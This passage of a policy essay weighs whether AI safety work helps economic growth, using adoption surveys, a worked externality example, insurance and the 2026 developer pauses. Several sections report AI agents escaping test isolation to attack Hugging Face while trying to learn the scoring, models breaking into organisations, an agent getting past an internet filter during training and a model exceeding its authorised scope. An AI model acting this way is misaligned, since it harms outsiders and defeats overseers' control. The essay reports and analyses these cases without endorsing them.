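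Of the firms that planned to use AI, 43% named unclear regulation as an obstacle, compared with 28% of all firms. They were only 5% of the sample, but they were the most likely to respond if the government removed an obstacle. The obstacle here was legal uncertainty, as the European Commission had argued in 2020. An architecture practice asked who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building's design. A court or a legislator could answer that question without making the tool safer.

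DSIT's published list of barriers does not include distrust, so a manager who distrusted AI had to choose ethical concerns, regulation or "other". When DSIT asked existing users what held back wider use, 2% mentioned confidentiality or data protection, apparently in their own words, since this was not a standard answer. In the FSB's survey, 39% of owners were worried about security. The gap exists partly because people can worry about AI and still use it, and probably also because people choose an answer read out to them far more often than they think of it unprompted. DSIT's survey may therefore understate distrust, just as the American Ipsos poll may overstate its importance.

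DSIT's follow-up interviews avoid some of this problem. Researchers asked 100 of the firms directly about trust. Many doubted AI's data security and accuracy, and firms that did not use AI were more likely to distrust it, often because they didn't understand how it would work in their business. Most firms said their doubts had neither prevented nor delayed their use of AI, though some said worries about customer data had. The firms had all agreed to be interviewed again, so they may not be typical, and managers may not know what drove a decision. Still, the interviews are the most direct British evidence on the first premise, and they suggest that distrust stops a minority of firms from using AI.

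Some of the non-users told the interviewers they would change their minds if they saw AI working in a firm of their own size and industry. One very small business wanted more confidence in AI's reliability and accuracy, and other firms asked for a list of approved tools. A good assurance scheme could supply that list, but firms that want to see a competitor succeed with AI first would still wait.

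The Office for National Statistics found that 35% of UK firms with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. In the same survey, 41% said nothing had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI in the previous three months. A lack of expertise was one of the most common barriers, affecting about 18% of firms with 100 to 249 employees. Between 7% and 14% of firms named cost, depending on their size, and fewer named regulation or their employees' concerns.

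The American evidence is similar. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) found that firms without AI in the US Census Bureau's business survey most often said it did not apply to their business. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, has asked only firms that have considered using AI why they don't use it. The reasons it lists include privacy, legal consequences and ethics. Because this leaves out firms that never saw a need for AI, these worries will tend to rank higher.

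The British surveys also leave out some of the sectors where safety should matter most. DSIT excluded health, education and public administration, and the ONS survey excludes finance, public hospitals and public schools, so neither covers a public hospital that needs a certified diagnostic tool. DSIT did include finance, where 81% of the firms that named unclear regulation called it a significant barrier.

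### Using AI more deeply

Distrust may affect how much firms let AI do more than whether they use it at all. Adoption in Britain is still shallow. Of the firms in the ONS survey that used AI, only 10% used it extensively, and the average number of AI technologies per firm had risen only from 1.4 to 1.6 since 2023. The pattern is similar among firms with fewer than 250 employees. According to SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI*, 21% used AI regularly and 6% had built it into daily work across the business.

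A firm takes little risk when it lets a chatbot draft an advertisement, because somebody reads the draft, but it takes more risk when it lets an agent issue refunds. In DSIT's survey, 32% of the firms that used or planned to use agents reported significant barriers to introducing them, compared with 18% for text generation. Larger firms were more likely to report that ethics or unclear regulation was holding back wider use.

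In City AM, software executive Rehan Jalil said that a North American bank had announced about 100 AI projects but could not switch on any of them until it had controls over what data the models could read and who could see the results. Jalil's company sells such controls, so he has an interest in telling this story. But it is plausible, because a bank that leaks one customer's records to another breaks the law.

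This version of the premise is stronger than the general one. It applies to the energy supplier, which could hand far more work to its agent if it knew how often the agent would leak data or pay the wrong refund. Even in this case, distrust is one obstacle among several. Among firms that already used AI, 54% told DSIT that limited skills were holding back wider use, more than twice the share that named ethics or regulation.

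### Whether certificates and rules make people use AI more

A survey can't show what people would do if AI were safer, or if someone certified that it was. To find out, a researcher would have to vary the certification and keep everything else the same. The energy supplier could do this quite cheaply by telling half its customers that an independent auditor had tested the agent, telling the other half nothing, and counting how many in each group used the agent instead of waiting on the phone for a human.

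Advocates of regulation more often rely on answers to a hypothetical question. Gilbert and Zandermann cite a late 2024 survey of 3,513 people by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which more than 70% of British adults said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up about ten points in two years. In the Melbourne study, 70% of people worldwide thought regulation was needed. Such answers are good evidence that a government could regulate AI without upsetting most voters, but they are poor evidence about adoption because respondents did not have to give up anything for the regulation or use anything afterwards. Someone can also feel more comfortable with AI and still have no need for it.

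Experiments with labels come closer to testing whether distrust holds adoption back. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues described uses of AI to 302 people and measured how a certification label affected their attitudes. The label significantly increased trust and stated willingness to use the systems, especially when the stakes were high. In separate interviews, they found that a label could ease worries about data and privacy. Worries about how well a system performed were harder to address, and according to the polls, people doubt accuracy most.

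The effect looks smaller when people's choices have real stakes. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, where participants' earnings depended on their decisions, accuracy labels led people to better AI systems but did not make them hand significantly more decisions to AI. The two results are compatible, because a label can make a product more attractive in a hypothetical choice but mostly affect which product people pick when they have several to choose from. An accuracy label is also different from a certificate that a system has passed a safety audit, and neither experiment followed firms or customers over months of ordinary use.

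Comparisons between countries give the growth argument little support. The ONS cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in which 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026. The figure was about 36% in the UK, and lower in France, Germany and Italy. If regulation strongly encouraged adoption, one might expect more use in the European Union, which has a general law on AI, than in the United States, which doesn't. The comparison is weak, because these countries also differ in their industries and the size of their firms. Most of the EU's duties for high-risk systems also had not yet begun to apply, so Europeans had seen little of the protection meant to reassure them.

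### The Hugging Face attack as a rough test

In July 2026, an accident happened of the kind safety advocates had warned about. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored.

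OpenAI's sales don't seem to have suffered from distrust, which suggests that distrust isn't strongly holding back adoption. The Business Times reported in mid-August that the company's revenue was running at over $40 billion a year. At the end of September, Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Nobody reported a fall, though a rise of that size in under seven weeks is hard to believe, and the two figures may not measure the same thing.

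The figures for users and firms are weaker evidence of the attack's effect because they mostly cover the time before it. The estimate of 700 million weekly users in Bengio and colleagues' report dates from February, and the ONS collected its 35% figure in June. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the share of American firms using AI, as measured by the Census Bureau, had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, nearly all of which must have come before the attack. These figures show that adoption was rising quickly when the attack happened, and they provide a baseline for judging later changes.

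Even a clear rise in adoption after the attack would not show that the attack had no effect, because we can't observe what adoption would have been without it. Suppose the share of firms using AI would have risen from 35% to 42% by the end of 2026, but the attack deterred some firms and the share rose only to 39%. The attack would have kept three in every hundred firms from using AI, but the published figures would still show growth. Companies also released better models in the same months, and many customers had contracts they couldn't leave immediately.

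Use can rise while trust falls, as it did among the FSB's small firms. Revenue is also a poor measure of how much authority customers give their agents. A bank might spend twice as much on AI in September as in June but, because of what happened at Hugging Face, bar all its agents from live accounts. OpenAI would record a good quarter even though the bank had become more cautious about the uses that might have raised its productivity most.

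The harm was also an externality, meaning that it fell on a company, Hugging Face, that neither sold nor bought the product. OpenAI's customers did not lose data or money in the attack, so those who cared only about their own business had little reason to leave. Customers might react very differently to an accident in their own systems, and the public to one that killed people. The attack is therefore evidence against the idea that any alarming incident will drive buyers away, but we can't infer from it what a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would do.

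### Voters and data centres

People who distrust AI can vote to slow it down while still using chatbots themselves. In November 2026, US voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm also cites an exit poll from the congressional elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an NBC exit poll with a similar result.

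The ballot measures are better evidence than the opinion polls because they are decisions with practical consequences. A company that can't build in one county may have to build later or somewhere more expensive. The total effect on growth is unclear, since developers may move to the next county. The exit poll is harder to interpret. It combined AI and data centres in one question, so voters worried about their electricity bills gave the same answer as those worried about losing control of AI. The result also doesn't show which candidates those voters preferred. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, but voters had many other reasons for choosing them.

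The proposals in Congress suggest that much of the resistance to data centres has little to do with how AI systems behave. One bill would make data centres pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need. Another would require them to disclose how much energy and water they use, and make their tax benefits depend on efficiency. In November the Senate voted by 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, have the federal energy regulator protect electricity customers from the costs. Safety work can't remove this obstacle to growth, although cheaper electricity might. A town worried about its water supply, for example, will object to a data centre just as much if AISI has tested every model inside.

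In Britain, the electricity grid has been a serious constraint on building data centres. Developers filed a record of more than 60 new proposals for data centres in England and Wales in 2025, but City AM reports that some projects in London and the South East faced waits of eight to ten years for a grid connection. New power lines would do more to speed up growth from AI in Britain than greater public trust would. That could change if voters began to act on the opinions they give pollsters. In Gilbert and Zandermann's survey, 39% saw AI as a risk to the economy and only 20% as an opportunity.

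Some proposals in Congress concern the behaviour of AI systems, and here safety work could help the industry. Crowell & Moring expects the recent break-ins by AI agents to make cybersecurity a priority for the new Congress. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would pause the development of advanced AI until a federal agency existed to protect the public. A pause would cost AI companies far more than losing the customers who might leave after a break-in. If the companies can prevent further break-ins, legislators will have one less reason to vote for the bill.

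This is the same argument about protection against accidents, except that Congress is reacting to the accident instead of frightened customers. It doesn't explain every bill. The FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, dates from June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. Its original sponsor, Jay Obernolte, is a Republican. Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain, with Democrats in control of Congress and a Republican in the White House.

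## Which safety work the market rewards, and where growth and safety conflict

Buyers will pay for safety that protects them, but they have much less reason to pay for safety that protects strangers. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers. Harm to strangers is an externality. Factory smoke is the usual example. The neighbours breathe it, but the price of the factory's goods does not cover their medical bills.

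### A safeguard worth 500 that the company won't buy

Suppose a company that sells an AI product is considering three safety measures. Measure A, more careful testing, costs 5 and cuts customers' expected losses due to the product's mistakes from 20 to 5. Customers who believe this will pay up to 15 more for the product, so the company adopts the measure and gains up to 10.

Measure B is a safeguard against misuse, and it also costs 5. Without it, there is a 0.1% chance that somebody will use the product to cause a loss of 1,000,000 to outsiders. With it, the chance is 0.05%. The expected loss falls from 1,000 to 500, so the safeguard is worth 500 to society, a hundred times what it costs. But if the company's total assets are 1,000, it can't lose more than that. To the company, the safeguard is worth 0.05% of 1,000, or 0.5, so the company doesn't buy it. And it is worth that much only if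 a court would trace the disaster to the company and take everything it owns.

The third measure is to delay the product for more testing. The delay costs the company 30 in lost sales and cuts the chance of the same disaster by 0.01 percentage points.

| Measure | Cost to the company | Value to society | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fewer mistakes | 5 | 15 | up to 15 |
| B: safeguard against misuse | 5 | 500 | 0.5 |
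| Delay | 30 | 100 | 0.1 |

The company buys only Measure A, which does society the least good. A richer company would have more to lose, so it would behave somewhat better. It would break even on the safeguard with assets of 10,000, but on the delay only with assets of 300,000. We should therefore expect rich companies to pay for cheap safeguards long before they accept expensive delays.

An individual customer has little incentive to insist on the safeguard, even though a disaster might kill them too. Refusing to buy would barely change the chance of a disaster, and the customer would have to do without a useful product.

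The largest AI companies have a lot to lose. Before Anthropic went public in November 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that the company's value was expected to top $1 trillion. But American regulators typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so a pandemic that killed a million people would be a loss of over $10 trillion. Anthropic's shareholders could lose at most about a tenth of that.

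The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find that a benevolent planner would pay a lot to avoid human extinction after an AI takeover, even if the risk were low, and might choose not to build such AI at all if the risk could not be reduced to zero. They conclude that the world invests alarmingly little in safety and alignment research, as one would expect if most of the benefit goes to people who aren't paying. The planner's preference for not building depends on the assumption that extra wealth eventually adds little to wellbeing. If wealth kept adding to wellbeing without limit, an enormous boom could outweigh the risk of extinction, though the planner would still pay heavily to reduce that risk. The model gives a value for lower risk, but a government can't use it to work out how much risk a given research programme would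 remove.

### Who pays for each kind of safety work

Reliability is the clearest example of safety work that customers will pay for. When the energy supplier's agent issues a wrong refund, the supplier loses the money and can switch to a more reliable model.

Data protection is less simple, because a leak of bank details harms the supplier's customers, who didn't choose the agent. The market rewards data protection largely because the law penalises companies for leaks. British and European regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for serious breaches, so the supplier will pay for an agent that doesn't leak.

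Whether customers will pay for a model that resists manipulation depends on who is manipulating it. In a prompt injection, an outsider tricks the agent and the supplier pays for the damage, so the supplier wants protection. In a jailbreak, a paying customer tries to get round the model's safeguards, perhaps to get help with a cyberattack, and other customers gain almost nothing when the safeguards hold. Only protection against prompt injection helps to sell the product, though the same engineers may work on both problems.

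Safeguards against biological weapons mainly protect people other than the buyer. They need continual upkeep, and they can annoy honest customers, such as a vaccine researcher whose question the model refuses to answer. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that people might get round its safeguards and that staff might accidentally disable them.

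Yet several developers strengthened these safeguards in 2025, so companies do some safety work that their customers don't pay for. Some may do it out of conscience or because they fear regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds recruitment as a reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this strategy a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates may praise a practice only because it helps them get hired. If so, rivals will overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Even if recruits are sincere, the pressure will last only as long as staff are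 scarce and care about these practices.

The market rewards some research on loss of control more than the rest. Clients will pay to avoid an agent that ignores its limits and deletes their files. Research on whether a much more capable model could escape all oversight protects everybody, and once a company publishes the results, its rivals can use them for free. Amodei counts this sharing as a benefit of his strategy, and it does benefit society, but it also gives each company a reason to wait for another to do the research.

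### Does alignment pay for itself?

The main objection to this division is that safety work often makes a product better. The *alignment tax* is whatever a developer gives up in capability, money or time to make a system aligned. If the tax is zero or negative, companies will do the work without outside pressure.

Training on human feedback is the best evidence for a negative tax. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People ranked a model's answers, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and the developers then trained the first model to produce answers that the second would score highly. Human evaluators preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT later that year. A technique that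 alignment researchers had helped develop thus made language models something people would pay for. The trained models did worse on some standard tests, though the researchers found a way to reduce the decline.

AE Studio, an American software company that also does alignment research, generalised from such cases in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024). It argued that alignment techniques can make AI systems more capable, so developers under competitive pressure would want to adopt them. If that is true of most alignment work, Measure B will often follow from Measure A without extra effort.

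Safety work that pays for itself least needs government money, so a ministry that accepts AE Studio's argument should leave it to the companies and fund whatever they neglect. Human feedback also teaches a model to please people, which isn't always good for them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, and later explained that it had used their thumbs-up ratings in training. Users complained because they could see the flattery, but they would be much less likely to notice if a model told them comforting things about a subject they didn't understand.

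In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far safety and capability overlap. Safetywashing means presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score summarizing its results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score captured about 71% of the variation in those results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each of a range of safety tests, and measured how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

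| What the safety test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing everyday moral rules | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not seeking power in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −46% |
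| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests closely tracked capability. A company could raise those scores just by training a larger model, and then announce progress on safety. The tests fall roughly into the same groups as the safety work above. Scores rose with capability on tests for false or unhelpful answers, which customers notice. Bigger models did no better, or did worse, on tests for jailbreaks and weapons knowledge, the problems outsiders have most reason to fear.

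The result for weapons knowledge follows almost automatically, because a model that knows more biology will also know more dangerous biology. It doesn't show whether the model's safeguards would hold. A test can still be useful despite a high correlation, since people benefit from truthful answers whatever produced them. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because its strongest models included Llama 3 70B, which is far behind the frontier of 2026, and the correlations may have changed.

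Later research has found cases where making a model safer also makes it less capable or more expensive to run. Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests made them worse at reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), from researchers at OpenAI, reports that developers can sometimes make a model's reasoning easier for overseers to check by replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be about as capable, but it needs more computing power for each answer, and customers have no obvious reason to pay for the extra computing.

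It is also hard to know which safety claims to believe. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its central claim. Only one person assessed the papers, and the sample is so small that as many as 28% of papers across the field could cite such a check. Even so, a government that wants to pay only for alignment work the market neglects has little independent evidence for identifying that work.

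### Certificates and insurance

The British government has tried to make AI safety a business. In November 2024, DSIT reported in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* that 524 firms in the UK sold AI assurance and together added about £1 billion a year to the economy. It forecast that this could pass £6.5 billion by 2035. Safety work would then contribute to growth directly, through fees and exports, even if it didn't increase trust in AI.

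The forecast depended on removing several obstacles. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), DSIT found that buyers couldn't judge the quality of assurance, that assessors lacked skills, and that companies wouldn't give them enough information. The department considered accrediting assurance firms but decided it was too early, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Instead, it chose to bring experts together to write a voluntary code of ethics and lay the groundwork for certifying individual professionals. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, due to open in spring 2026. These measures would help firms sell more and better checks but would not oblige a developer to buy a check on catastrophic risk.

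Without such an obligation, a developer will pay only what the check is worth to it. In the example above, the company could sensibly pay an auditor a few units to prove that Measure A worked, because customers would then pay up to 15 more. It would pay at most 0.5 for proof that the safeguard against misuse worked, because that is the most it could save by avoiding the disaster. The £6.5 billion could therefore consist almost entirely of checks on accuracy, bias and data protection. Those checks would be useful, but a government couldn't infer from the industry's size that the worst risks had fallen.

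Insurance could do better, because an insurer that pays for accidents has its own reason to prevent them. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured. Boilers exploded often enough for the company to learn the causes, and no single explosion could ruin it. A few companies now hope to do the same for AI. Since 2025, the Canadian firm Armilla has offered cover, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when AI products perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with a standard that the agents must meet. Both could help the energy supplier, because its losses from wrong refunds are frequent enough for an insurer to estimate and small enough for it to cover.

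For a catastrophe, the developer's limited assets weaken the incentive again. A company that can lose only 1,000 has no reason to insure itself for more. If it adopts the safeguard against misuse, the insurer's expected payout falls by 0.05% of 1,000, so the insurer can offer a discount of at most 0.5, too little to justify a safeguard that costs 5. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem", in which people who cannot pay for all the harm they might do take too little care. A government could require the company to carry cover of 10,000, which would raise the discount to 5 and make the safeguard worth buying. The government would have to require cover of 300,000 to make the delay worthwhile.

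Insurers may be unable to provide that much. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurers worry more about a single fault in a widely used model causing thousands of claims at once than about one very large claim. Pravda.Ru's *Anthropic S-1 Warns of AI Existential Risks and Shutdown Resistance* reports that Anthropic has warned investors that insurers may lack the capacity to cover catastrophic AI losses. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, but such a warning would fit what the insurers have done. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together cover about $16 billion, and the law limits their liability to roughly that amount. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within a year a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds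 of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei later wrote that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but that liability alone would not ensure safety. Mowshowitz, who criticises much else in Amodei's essays, agrees. The example supports them both, because a company cannot lose more than it owns in a lawsuit, so the threat of one does not make it account for harm beyond that amount.

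### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their own work for safety, but one company's reasons were closer to its commercial interests than the other's.

OpenAI acted first, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. For two weeks it stopped part of its reinforcement learning, a stage in which developers reward a model for good results. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After finding that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

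In September, one of OpenAI's agents got round a filter meant to keep it off the internet during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

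These decisions cost money, but customers had some reason to want them. A bank doesn't want an agent that goes beyond its instructions, however clever it is. OpenAI also faced lawsuits, a Senate inquiry and possible regulation if it let another break-in happen. The pauses also protected outsiders. OpenAI may have cared about them, but we can't tell how much from the decisions alone.

On 12 September, in the first *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued for a more expensive measure, which was to slow the growth of models' capabilities across the industry so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that more capable agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company, companies in democratic countries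 would agree limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leader can benefit when everyone slows down, because its rivals lose the chance to catch up. So a company's call for a general slowdown is fairly weak evidence that it will sacrifice anything for safety, and a delay it accepts alone is much better evidence.

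Anthropic announced such a delay on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. It had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. IANS reported in *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* that Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained, more capable model to help build its successor.

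Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic is using the delay to move more than 100 further employees to safety projects. It has also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. Some of this is good business. Preventing the theft of a model's weights protects the company's most valuable asset, as well as any strangers the thief might use them to attack. Work to make the next model better aligned is harder to classify, because it could both give customers a more obedient product and lower the risk to everyone else.

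The delay may have set Anthropic back less than it seems. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company released new versions of two models on 9 November, shortly before its share sale. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether the delay might be safetywashing, since Anthropic could have finished training one set of models and be moving on to the next stage. Another replied that a false public claim of this size would probably lead someone inside the company to speak out.

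There is some evidence that the delay is real. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic disclosed it to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing where a false statement carries legal risk. The filing was dated 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's announcement. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic also warned in it that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. The embedded evaluators might eventually be able to confirm when training started, which would be stronger evidence than Anthropic's own statements.

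Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is good evidence that the news did not worry investors much, perhaps because they thought a six-week delay would do little harm, or because they doubted that the company would lose any sales. It is not good evidence that investors reward caution, which would support the growth argument. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that evening, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. Investors who had read the October filing also already knew about the delay.

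Companies also face strong commercial pressure to put growth ahead of safety. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years. They can profit from that spending only if they stay ahead of their competitors and of cheaper models that anyone can download. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company will owe much of that money whether or not it has a new model to sell, so a long delay is far more expensive than a short one.

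### Can the growth argument justify a delay?

The growth argument can justify a delay that customers want. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have ignored its users' instructions, OpenAI could reasonably expect to sell more in the long run by fixing it before release. Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to defend on these grounds, because the company already had products that customers were buying, and Amodei was worried about future models that might do far greater harm.

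A company can still argue that a disaster anywhere would hurt its business. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier model, even a competitor's, could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This accident version of the growth argument gives every company an interest in the safety of the whole industry, but not necessarily enough reason to delay alone.

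Suppose there are four AI companies, each worth 100,000, and a disaster at any one of them would ruin all four. If one company delays, it pays 30 and cuts the chance of a disaster by 0.01 percentage points. That saves each company an expected 10, or 40 in total. The industry gains 10 overall, but the company that delays loses 20. If all four delay, each pays 30 and saves 40, so each comes out 10 ahead. But each would do even better if only the other three delayed, because it would save 30 and pay nothing, so no company delays without an enforceable agreement.

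Real companies have another reason to want an agreement. Much of what a company loses by delaying alone is business that moves to its competitors, which it wouldn't lose if they all delayed together. Competition law may forbid rivals to agree on a delay by themselves, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. By November, he was asking for legislation that would let regulators block training or release when the risks were unacceptable. UA.News quotes him as saying that law was the only way to "ensure widespread compliance". A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal for flexible limits on how far AI should surpass humans.

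A law passed in Washington would not bind developers in China. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than six to twelve months behind American ones, and he opposes a complete halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A long American delay might move both the growth and the danger abroad. A six-week delay would use up only part of the lead, as long as it doesn't cause a series of further delays.

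A delay also harms the people who would have used the product. In the first example, the delay was worth 100 to outsiders and cost the company 30. If customers lost more than 70 by waiting, society would be worse off. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, six weeks could matter a great deal to someone already ill. He also thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. Nobody has reliable figures for either effect, so economists cannot yet calculate how long a delay should be.

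Advocates of safety usually reply that long-run growth depends on avoiding catastrophe. The British economy produces about £3 trillion a year. Suppose a delay reduces the chance of permanently losing all of it by 0.01 percentage points. On average, that reduction is worth £300 million for each future year. If the delay costs the economy £3 billion, it breaks even after ten years, ignoring interest. A minister should therefore accept the delay if they care about the next generation's income, but not if they look only as far as the next election.

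This reply is sound if the estimates of risk are roughly right, but it no longer depends on trust or adoption, since the delay would be worth just as much if everyone already trusted AI completely and used it all day. The reply also values people only for what they produce. By this reasoning, a pandemic that killed mainly pensioners would hardly be worth preventing, because it would hardly reduce economic output.

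## How safety advocates and companies make the case

People who tell governments that safety brings growth usually want something from them. Researchers want money for research, companies want customers and sometimes new laws, and campaigners want anything from computing credits to a ban on the most advanced AI. Because they all use much the same words, a minister who agrees with them may not know which policy they want.

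### Researchers who want money for research

In April 2025, Singapore hosted a conference on priorities for AI safety research, attended by more than 100 people from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), says that a trusted ecosystem "helps people embrace AI with confidence" and gives innovation the most space "while avoiding backlash".

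The 2026 edition keeps that sentence almost word for word but changes the sentences around it. The 2025 edition said that AI held "significant promise of transformation". The 2026 edition describes the promise as "boosting economic growth and accelerating scientific advances", and it includes responsible adoption among the reasons for investing in research. In this case, at least, the discussion of growth did not displace the discussion of danger, which became more specific. The 2026 edition mentions a growing number of real incidents, and it says that science does not adequately cover "some severe risks", where the 2025 edition said that it did not fully cover all risks.

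Both editions call for faster investment in research and encourage rivals to share some of the results. Some contributors would receive that money. Both editions exclude research on AI policy, although the 2026 edition says better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers.

The contributors in 2025 included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as someone from ControlAI, a British group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. All of them contributed as individuals. The document doesn't say what governments should require of companies, so they had little to argue about, which probably helps explain why they could all take part.

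### Alignment for conservatives

AE Studio, the software company that argues alignment can add capability, took its case to Republican lawmakers before Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Its staff told other safety advocates about the pitch in *Making a conservative case for alignment*, writing that if alignment makes AI more useful, then "investing in alignment is investing in US tech leadership". This version of the growth argument relies more on national strength than on public trust.

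AE Studio says, though, that the lawmakers and their staff first became interested when they heard about the danger. The company explained how little developers understand about the inside of their models, then described security weaknesses at the leading companies and Chinese theft of their technology. After that, it offered alignment research as a way to keep America ahead. AE Studio is recommending its own approach, but its account suggests that usefulness alone did not persuade them.

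A few months later, Judd Rosenblatt, who runs AE Studio, turned the pitch into policy proposals. *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025) compared alignment to the design of the F-16, a light fighter that military leaders first dismissed as impractical but air forces around the world later bought. He asked the government to give grants, computing credits or preferential contracts to firms that adopt good alignment methods, "Without Penalizing Nonadoption". He also wanted AI agents to do alignment research on a large scale, and federally supported computing centres to set aside some capacity for "capability-friendly alignment R&D". He described heavy regulation and pauses as one extreme and unrestrained acceleration as the other.

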